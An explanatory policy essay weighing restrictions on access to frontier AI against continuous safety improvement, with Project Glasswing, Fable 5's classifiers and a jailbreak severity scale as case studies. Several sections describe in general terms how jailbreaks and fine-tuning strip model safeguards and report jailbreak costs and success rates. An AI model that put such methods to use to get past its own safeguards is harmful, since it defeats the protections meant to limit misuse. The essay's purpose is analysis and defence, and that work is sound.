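# Restricting access to powerful AI, improving its safety processes, and the problem of uneven national restrictions

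## What is the difference between restricting AI and improving its safety processes?

Governments and companies have two broad ways to lower the risk that someone will do serious harm with a powerful AI model. The first is access restriction, which covers any rule, set by a company or a state, that limits who may use, download or build the model. The second is process improvement, in which the developer tests the model, releases it for people to use, monitors it for misuse, repairs the protections that fail, and repeats the cycle.

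The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In June 2026 these included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Because such models are general-purpose, a developer cannot easily release the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. For example, a model that finds security flaws in a program is as helpful to an intruder who wants to exploit them as to an engineer who wants to fix them.

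### Who holds the weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Training costs a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it.

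Under hosted access, the model file stays with the developer, and users send requests to the developer's machines over the internet and receive answers. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper on this arrangement, argues that it gives the developer more scope to control use and prevent tampering than software on users' own hardware does. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host can watch for odd behaviour, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the protections or retire the model. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. As an intermediate option, some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without handing over the file.

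The difference shows most clearly in safeguards, the measures that stop or limit harmful use of an available model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it rates as dangerous. To get past these safeguards on a hosted model, a user needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats them, and the host may notice the attempt. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards more easily, by leaving out the classifier and training the refusals away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, but there the provider can detect the attack and revoke access.

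Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends on where its weights are. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two hosted models, the company announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Open weights can't be withdrawn this way. Download sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file still has it and can post it elsewhere. Open-weight models are also harder to fix. A host can install a fix once for every user, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI,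 therefore describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

Releasing open weights can still be reasonable, because people can run the models offline, keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect, and examine them in ways no host permits. The largest models also take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Hosting doesn't guarantee control either, since a thief who copies a hosted model's weights can do everything that someone who downloaded an open model can do.

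### From staged release to a ban

Access restrictions run from a short delay to an outright prohibition. In rough order of strictness, the main kinds are these:

1. Staged release: the developer starts with a small group or a smaller version and widens access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, recounts.
2. Vetted users: only people or organisations that pass a check get in. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a few entities that the US government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).
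3. Limits by nationality or country: access depends on citizenship or place. Such a limit can reach people inside the country too, since US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export, a "deemed export".
4. Licences for weights or chips: under an export control, a company needs a state licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. A government can apply one to a file of weights or to the specialised chips that run and train models.
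5. A ban on building: nobody may make systems above some level of capability. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, describes a proposal by Andrea Miotti for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and calls it "rather draconian".

This ranking reflects what each rule forbids on paper, and the effects in practice can differ. A nationality limit is milder than a ban on paper, but a company can apply it only if it knows its users' nationalities, which most consumer software firms have never had to find out. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls for this purpose. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, judges that sorting users quickly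 would have been nearly impossible for such a widely distributed product. As a result, an order about foreigners also shut out Americans.

Toh and Jain distinguish between deciding how capable a system may become and deciding who may obtain a given capability. A ban on building a system is the first kind of decision, while staged release, vetting and nationality limits are the second. Chip licences don't fit neatly into either category, because they control who gets the means to build.

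For a developer deciding about a finished model, the milder options can also be placed on one scale, according to how long they delay broad access. The economist Joshua Gans takes this approach in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a formal model in which the length of the exclusive period and the legal liability for harm vary together. In this model, withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be the best choice. A longer exclusive period gives more time to prepare while attackers have no access, but everyone else has to wait longer. The best period can be shorter when broad availability is worth more.

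### A cycle from factories and airlines

Process improvement is older than AI. Quality managers use a cycle called plan–do–check–act, in which they plan a change, carry it out, check the result, act on the findings, and begin again. The idea goes back to the physicist Walter Shewhart, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The international standards body ISO (2023) applied the same method to AI in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI risks but not the details of particular applications.

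Aviation is the more instructive precedent because failures there kill people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Management System* describes two connected loops. Before a change goes into service, staff analyse the system, identify hazards, assess the risk and design controls. Once it is in service, they collect operating data, assess whether the controls work and correct what does not. If they find a new hazard or an ineffective control, they return to the first loop and repeat the analysis.

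The airline industry took most of a century to start looking for hazards before they caused crashes. Early on, it learned from the crashes themselves. For example, manufacturers fitted warnings after aircraft crashed because pilots had forgotten to lower the landing gear. Airlines now share safety data, and in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins (2025) urges AI companies to do the same. Higgins places the turning point in 1997, when companies, unions and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and began to look for warning signs in the records of ordinary flights and in anonymous reports that carried no punishment. Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

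That figure does not prove what monitoring and repair can do alone. Aviation has the best-known improvement cycle of any industry, but the US National Academies describe its safety management as also including certification and regulatory approval before a new technology goes into use.

For an AI model the cycle has five steps. The developer tests the model, often by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. It releases the model with safeguards and monitors use for signs that someone has got past them. Then it repairs the weakness and tests again, because a repair can fail and attackers change their methods. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the model's safeguards red-teamed for thousands of hours, with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations taking part. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that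 its staff could study jailbreaks. The company suspected that no provider could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so monitoring, repair and retesting are as necessary as the first tests.

Developers can monitor and repair a released model only if they host it. The publisher of an open-weight model can test as thoroughly as anyone before release and apply what it learns to its next model, but it cannot see how people use the copies already released. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set their pre-release warning levels more cautiously for open-weight models, because they cannot rely on monitoring and repair after release to catch a mistake.

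### Using both, and paying for both

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that makes a hosted model write working attack software. Restricting access would cut off some users, perhaps all but a vetted few, but it would leave the flaw in place. A malicious vetted user, or someone who stole a vetted user's password, could still exploit it. Improving the safety process would fix the flaw without cutting off users, but anyone who knew the jailbreak could keep using it until the fix was ready. Each approach covers a gap in the other, which is a good reason to use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists user vetting, staged release and continuous monitoring together as ways to reduce risk.

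Some measures both restrict AI and improve its safety processes. A staged release limits access for a while, and before the next stage the developer can fix problems that early users found. Pre-release review adds a round of testing by a government or an authorised body, and it is also a restriction if the reviewer can block the release rather than only advise.

Restricting AI and improving its safety processes compete for time, money and political attention. They compete most clearly for time, because while only a small group can use a model, its developer sees only that group's uses and misses faults that wider use would reveal. Releasing the model sooner reveals those faults, but the public bears the risk.

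Both approaches also draw money from the same budgets. Identity checks and controlled research environments need staff and upkeep. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favours restricted channels for the riskiest models but concedes the "real operational demands". Monitoring is expensive too, and Anthropic admitted that its 30-day data rule had real drawbacks with customers.

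Political attention is harder to measure. RUSI warns that a preoccupation with who may use the most advanced models can crowd out basic security work, such as proper login controls, resistance to phishing and checks on purchased software. It presents this as a danger, not a measured effect, but the worry is reasonable because an order to cut off a model attracts more news coverage than better login controls do.

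### One country restricts, another publishes

So far we have assumed that the restricting authority controls the only model of concern. Suppose instead that country A orders a developer to hold back a model for twelve months because it is too good at breaking into computers. Four months after the model first showed that ability, a developer in country B publishes the weights of a similar one. The second developer may have built its model through its own research or, if A's model ever had outside users, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. Anyone in A with the necessary hardware can now run B's model.

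The four months are the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in one model and its appearance in a rival or open-weight model. The time A's restriction gains (the effective delay) is the planned delay or the capability lag, whichever is shorter. A planned for twelve months and gained four. If B's developer had needed eighteen months, A would have gained all twelve. A can lose more than time if risky activity abroad grows in response and cancels part of A's safety gain (leakage), or if companies move work or sales to the country with the lightest rules (regulatory arbitrage).

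A milder version of this happened in 2025. Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, flagged Claude Opus 4 as posing a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the same period, the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1. Özcan and colleagues report that by July R1 was ahead of Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks, but they acknowledge that those benchmarks do not correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The case is therefore good evidence that a rival can publish a model with similar general ability, but much weaker evidence that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

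Better safety processes in country A do not close the gap. A's developers can keep monitoring and repairing the models they host, but they cannot monitor or repair copies of B's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, because the risks cross borders once the weights are released, and nobody can recall them.

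## What is the case for restricting access?

Supporters of restriction start from the fact that nobody can correct some mistakes with AI afterwards. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A capable enough model could help someone do severe harm that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a new pathogen or shutting down a power grid.
2. Once a developer publishes the weights of such a model, nobody can recall them. A host can cut off the users of a closed model, but that doesn't undo an attack they have already carried out.
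3. Defences against many of these harms are possible, but people need time to build and install them.
4. Developers should therefore give a dangerous new capability to trusted defenders first and to everyone else later.

The first two steps give a company a reason to wait, because it can still release its model later if it was too cautious. But waiting can also do lasting damage, for example if criminals break into a hospital that the model could have helped to protect. So the argument favours waiting only where early release risks much larger or less reversible harm than waiting does. That is plausible for engineered pathogens but less obvious for ordinary cybercrime.

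The fourth step also relies on two unstated assumptions, that trusted users will spend the extra time on defence and that whoever picks them can tell them from untrustworthy users.

### Denial and delay

A restriction can aim to keep a capability from untrusted people permanently, or only to delay their getting it. Permanent denial fails as soon as one hostile group gets the capability, but a delay can succeed even if everyone eventually gets it, provided that defenders have used the time well.

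In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues for delaying access to powerful AI rather than denying it. She accepts most of the case for strict controls: AI is advancing quickly, it could make massively harmful attacks much easier, enough people would attempt them, and society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent models with these capabilities from spreading, by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards.

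Her reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper once someone has reached it. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers whatever the largest systems can do at the moment, so a government can concentrate on the few companies that own enormous computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers one ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, in any system that has it. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wanted to deny access permanently could start by monitoring a few data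 centres, but would eventually have to monitor anyone with a good computer.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for restricting access to a technology over the long term. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the controls as requiring an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It adds that governments could enforce them at least partly because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

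Toner also thinks opponents of controls should address the danger that remains even if denying access can't work. She proposes instead treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Defenders could prepare for cyberattacks by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into common defensive software and planning for recovery. They could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as sketches. Many of them need no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work of this kind to complement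 limits on what models can do.

There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can postpone wide availability, and Toner supports limited, targeted restrictions for this purpose. Researchers can also recognise a dangerous ability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Earlier recognition does not restrict anyone's access. According to Toner, the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun by 2025.

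She doesn't promise that the buffers will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### What a head start is worth

Delaying attackers' access to a new model can give defenders time to repair the systems it could be used to break into. Suppose that the model can break into a large number of systems, that only defenders have it, and that each week they repair 10% of the systems still exposed. The share still exposed after *t* weeks is 0.9 to the power *t*, which is 90% after one week, 81% after two, and about 28% after 12. With no head start, attackers would have found all of them exposed.

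Most of the gain comes in the first 12 weeks, which protect 72% of the systems. Another 12 weeks would protect only another 20%. The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. At a repair rate of 20% a week, a 12-week head start leaves about 7% of systems exposed, slightly fewer than a 24-week head start at 10%. If nobody repairs anything, the delay only postpones the attacks.

Ten per cent a week is optimistic. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. At a constant rate, that is about 5.4% a week and would leave 51% exposed after 12 weeks. For flaws with no known exploitation, the median was 107 days, and about 58% would still be exposed. Moody's, the credit-rating company, used data from February 2026 on flaws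 disclosed over the previous two years, so repair times may have changed since. It also counted from the day a flaw became public, whereas a defender with early access to a model still has to find the flaw and get someone to write the patch.

Assuming a constant rate is also optimistic, because organisations tend to fix the easy cases first and some old devices never get a patch. Some systems also matter more than others. If the remaining 28% includes a national grid's control system, the figure greatly overstates what the head start has achieved. The head start achieves more if the first repairs go to software that thousands of other organisations rely on, which is a good reason to choose the early users by how many people depend on them.

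### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose its early users roughly this way in April 2026. It judged its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it offered access for defensive work instead of making the model generally available. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

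One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The people who maintain these open-source projects have patched both flaws.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so it was planning to delay access rather than deny it permanently.

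In its May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after one month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. There is no public total for the partners' repairs, and the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

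The open-source work is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. They cover flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found. On 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without outside review) | 5,087 |
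| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Almost seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. This figure counts patches that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them. In May they had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. Anthropic explained then that the reports were recent, that it was probably missing some unannounced patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. Many of the November reports were recent too, but maintainers were still overloaded.

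VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026), put the dashboard's count at 421 in early September. In November it was 629, a gain of 208. But the ledger of flaws that Anthropic had reported or planned to report grew by 4,613 entries in the same period, so repair was falling behind on either count.

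The totals also overstate the danger. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without that check, some at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Garrity found that, among findings both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

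Some critics doubt that Mythos can do much that public models can't. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details needed to check. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The case for restricting Mythos therefore rests more on its skill at attack than on the number of flaws it finds.

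VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, since few attackers could have had access to the model, and nobody knows what they would have done with it in April.

### Costs that no design removes

Every restriction shuts out some people who would have used the capability well. In June, when Anthropic had given access to about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Small and mid-sized companies are unlikely to be among the first to get access, though Moody's analysts expect them to become more attractive targets as AI makes attacks cheaper.

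Anthropic replies that a defender often needs only the model's results, not the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a security alert or a suggested patch. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan their own code, but they cannot ask it for an attack. In October the company introduced three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

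Anthropic has also restricted the dangerous ability while releasing the rest. Nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has safeguards that block risky cybersecurity work. A US government directive forced Fable 5 offline three days later. These steps leave fewer people out, but an independent researcher who wants to probe the full model, or a small charity without a business subscription, may still be waiting.

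Restriction also gives power to whoever decides which users to trust. Even a fair and careful gatekeeper will sometimes reject an applicant who should have been accepted, and early access is worth money to a company that sells security products. Rivals will also eventually match any model worth restricting, which limits how long the delay can last.

### Costs that depend on the design

The gatekeeper's power depends on the rules. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases and export controls are concentrating control of AI in a few companies and US agencies. The think tank also worries about motive, because the government tightened its policy soon after a public dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. An official with the power to delay a model for safety reasons could also use that power to punish its developer.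 Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind, but it mainly objects to making such restrictions permanent or routine.

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. It contrasts two ways for a state to get access for its own evaluators. The EU's AI Office acts under a published law, while the US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold that no outsider can examine. Public criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would answer much of the complaint about power, but not all of it, because the few companies that can build frontier models would still have the first say over access.

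Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation objects to requiring companies to get government permission before they release a model. The White House was considering such a rule in spring 2026, and an adviser compared it to the approval of new medicines. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that AI models are more like software or publishing, where US law punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring permission first. He points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop models in months. He also expects that the rule would make technical decisions political, and that foreign developers would keep developing models regardless.

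These objections don't apply to a company that stages its own release, as Anthropic did in April. Whether government review is too slow depends on the deadline. According to Stimson, the June order provides for federal screening of up to 30 days, far less than five years. The political risk is harder to remove, since a deadline doesn't stop an official from refusing for bad reasons. An advisory review would avoid that risk, but it couldn't stop a dangerous release. The argument for restriction is strongest when nobody can reverse the harm or find the person responsible. Castro's comparison with publishing is weakest in those cases, because punishment afterwards is little help.

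Castro would rather spend money on the government's AI testing centre, voluntary testing with companies and better cybersecurity. Stimson also fears that restriction diverts money and attention from repairs, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, for 2027. Stimson gives no evidence that spending on access controls caused the proposed cut, and a government could pay for both access controls and repairs. The objection is still serious because, as the worked example shows, a delay is only as useful as the repairs people make during it.

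Glasswing put most of its money into finding flaws. The original $100 million was in credits for using a model, which can't pay volunteers for their time, and the cash donations came to $4 million. In August Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits, this time for organisations that help open-source projects with scanning, patching and other security work. Checking reports before sending them also saves maintainers' time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding and attaches reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of them are now fixed.

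## How does continuous improvement make AI safer, and where does it fail?

Process improvement makes a model safer if its developer finds and fixes failures faster than attackers find new ones. The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are a good example of this process because Anthropic has published what they block, how it changed them, and some of the drawbacks of those changes for users.

### What the classifiers on Fable 5 block

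When a classifier rates a request or an answer as dangerous, the system stops Fable 5 from answering, tells the user and sends the request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to tell four kinds of use apart:

| Kind of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
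| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other public models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reading security logs | Allow |

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do much the same things as criminals, but with permission. A classifier usually can't tell from a request whether someone has permission, so Anthropic expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it can allow it only for people it knows to be legitimate. Anthropic therefore needs a form of access restriction to make the classifiers less of a nuisance to professionals.

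Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and the developer has to choose how to trade one mistake against the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous. A lenient setting might stop 90 of them and wrongly block 500 harmless requests, while a strict setting might stop 99 and wrongly block 5,000. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The margin also makes some jailbreaks harmless, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier often reaches only the harmless requests inside the margin.

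Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to refuse, limits some kinds of access and searches past use for patterns of misuse. If three safeguards each missed 10% of attacks, and missed them independently, 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. The true figure is probably higher, since a request disguised well enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

### Outside reports and the severity score

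Soon after the launch in June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The report led to the government order that took the model offline. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

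Companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious such a report was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
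- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find it or get hold of it.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example when they expect a repair to take a long time, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0.

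Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, but one that lets a model find it today rates zero because every scanner already detects it. By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Amazon finding would also score little or nothing for capability gain.

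Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. But if other companies release dangerous models with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower score, even though the world has become less safe.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the new scale but object that developers grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules. A developer that boasts of withstanding outside testers has a reason to understate how serious a successful attack was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals and, later, a separate organisation to do the grading.

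### How strong safeguards have become

Universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of dangerous requests, worry testers most. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looks for them by attacking models as a hostile expert would. In one test, its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Against another leading system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Yet by December 2025, when it published these results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The difficulty of breaking a system depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into its safeguards, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

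Hours of expert labour may also be a poor guide to how difficult jailbreaking will be in future. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Some developers' models are much harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

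$14,000 is a large improvement on $58, but it is not much money for a criminal gang. FAR.AI warns that it assumed a low-effort attacker and tried only some of the known attacks. That caution proved justified five days later, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, reported that 11 from its collection worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Its testing of Fable 5 ended early, when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum. Testing with known jailbreaks also presumably makes any new model look safer than it is, because its developer has had time to train against them.

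The number of requests wrongly blocked depends on how much the classifiers cover. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described an early Anthropic version aimed mainly at questions about chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reported a successor that needed much less computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

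Fable 5 started at the other extreme, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic judged that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Over the summer the company rewrote the rules that define dangerous content, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients can now ask about lab results, but Fable 5 still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for their research. An average over all traffic doesn't show this, because the restrictions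 mostly affect a few groups of users.

### Falling failure rates and rising attempts

A lower bypass rate doesn't guarantee fewer successful attacks. Suppose that 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, and that each round of testing and repair halves the rate. After five rounds it is

1% × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03%.

If attempts stay at 10,000, successes fall from 100 to about three. But if attempts rise to 100,000 over the same period, successes fall only to about 31. If attempts doubled every round, successes would not fall at all.

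The lower bypass rate also gives the host time to notice an attacker. Suppose the host suspends an account after 100 attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. At a 1% bypass rate, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once before the suspension. At 0.03%, the chance is about 3%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Once someone finds a working jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer fixes the flaw, so how quickly the developer fixes it matters as much as the bypass rate. The harm from each success can also grow. Thirty-one successes with a model that can shut down a hospital network could be worse than 100 with a model that writes clumsy phishing emails.

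Airlines have achieved roughly the improvement in this example. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, report that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold reduction, slightly more than five halvings, took about half a century.

AI developers work under harder conditions than the aviation industry does. Accident investigators can usually recover an aircraft's flight recorders, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Attackers change tactics after a flaw is fixed, whereas the weather doesn't adapt to aircraft repairs. Airlines also fly the same types for decades, so what they learn about an aircraft stays useful, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after two months.

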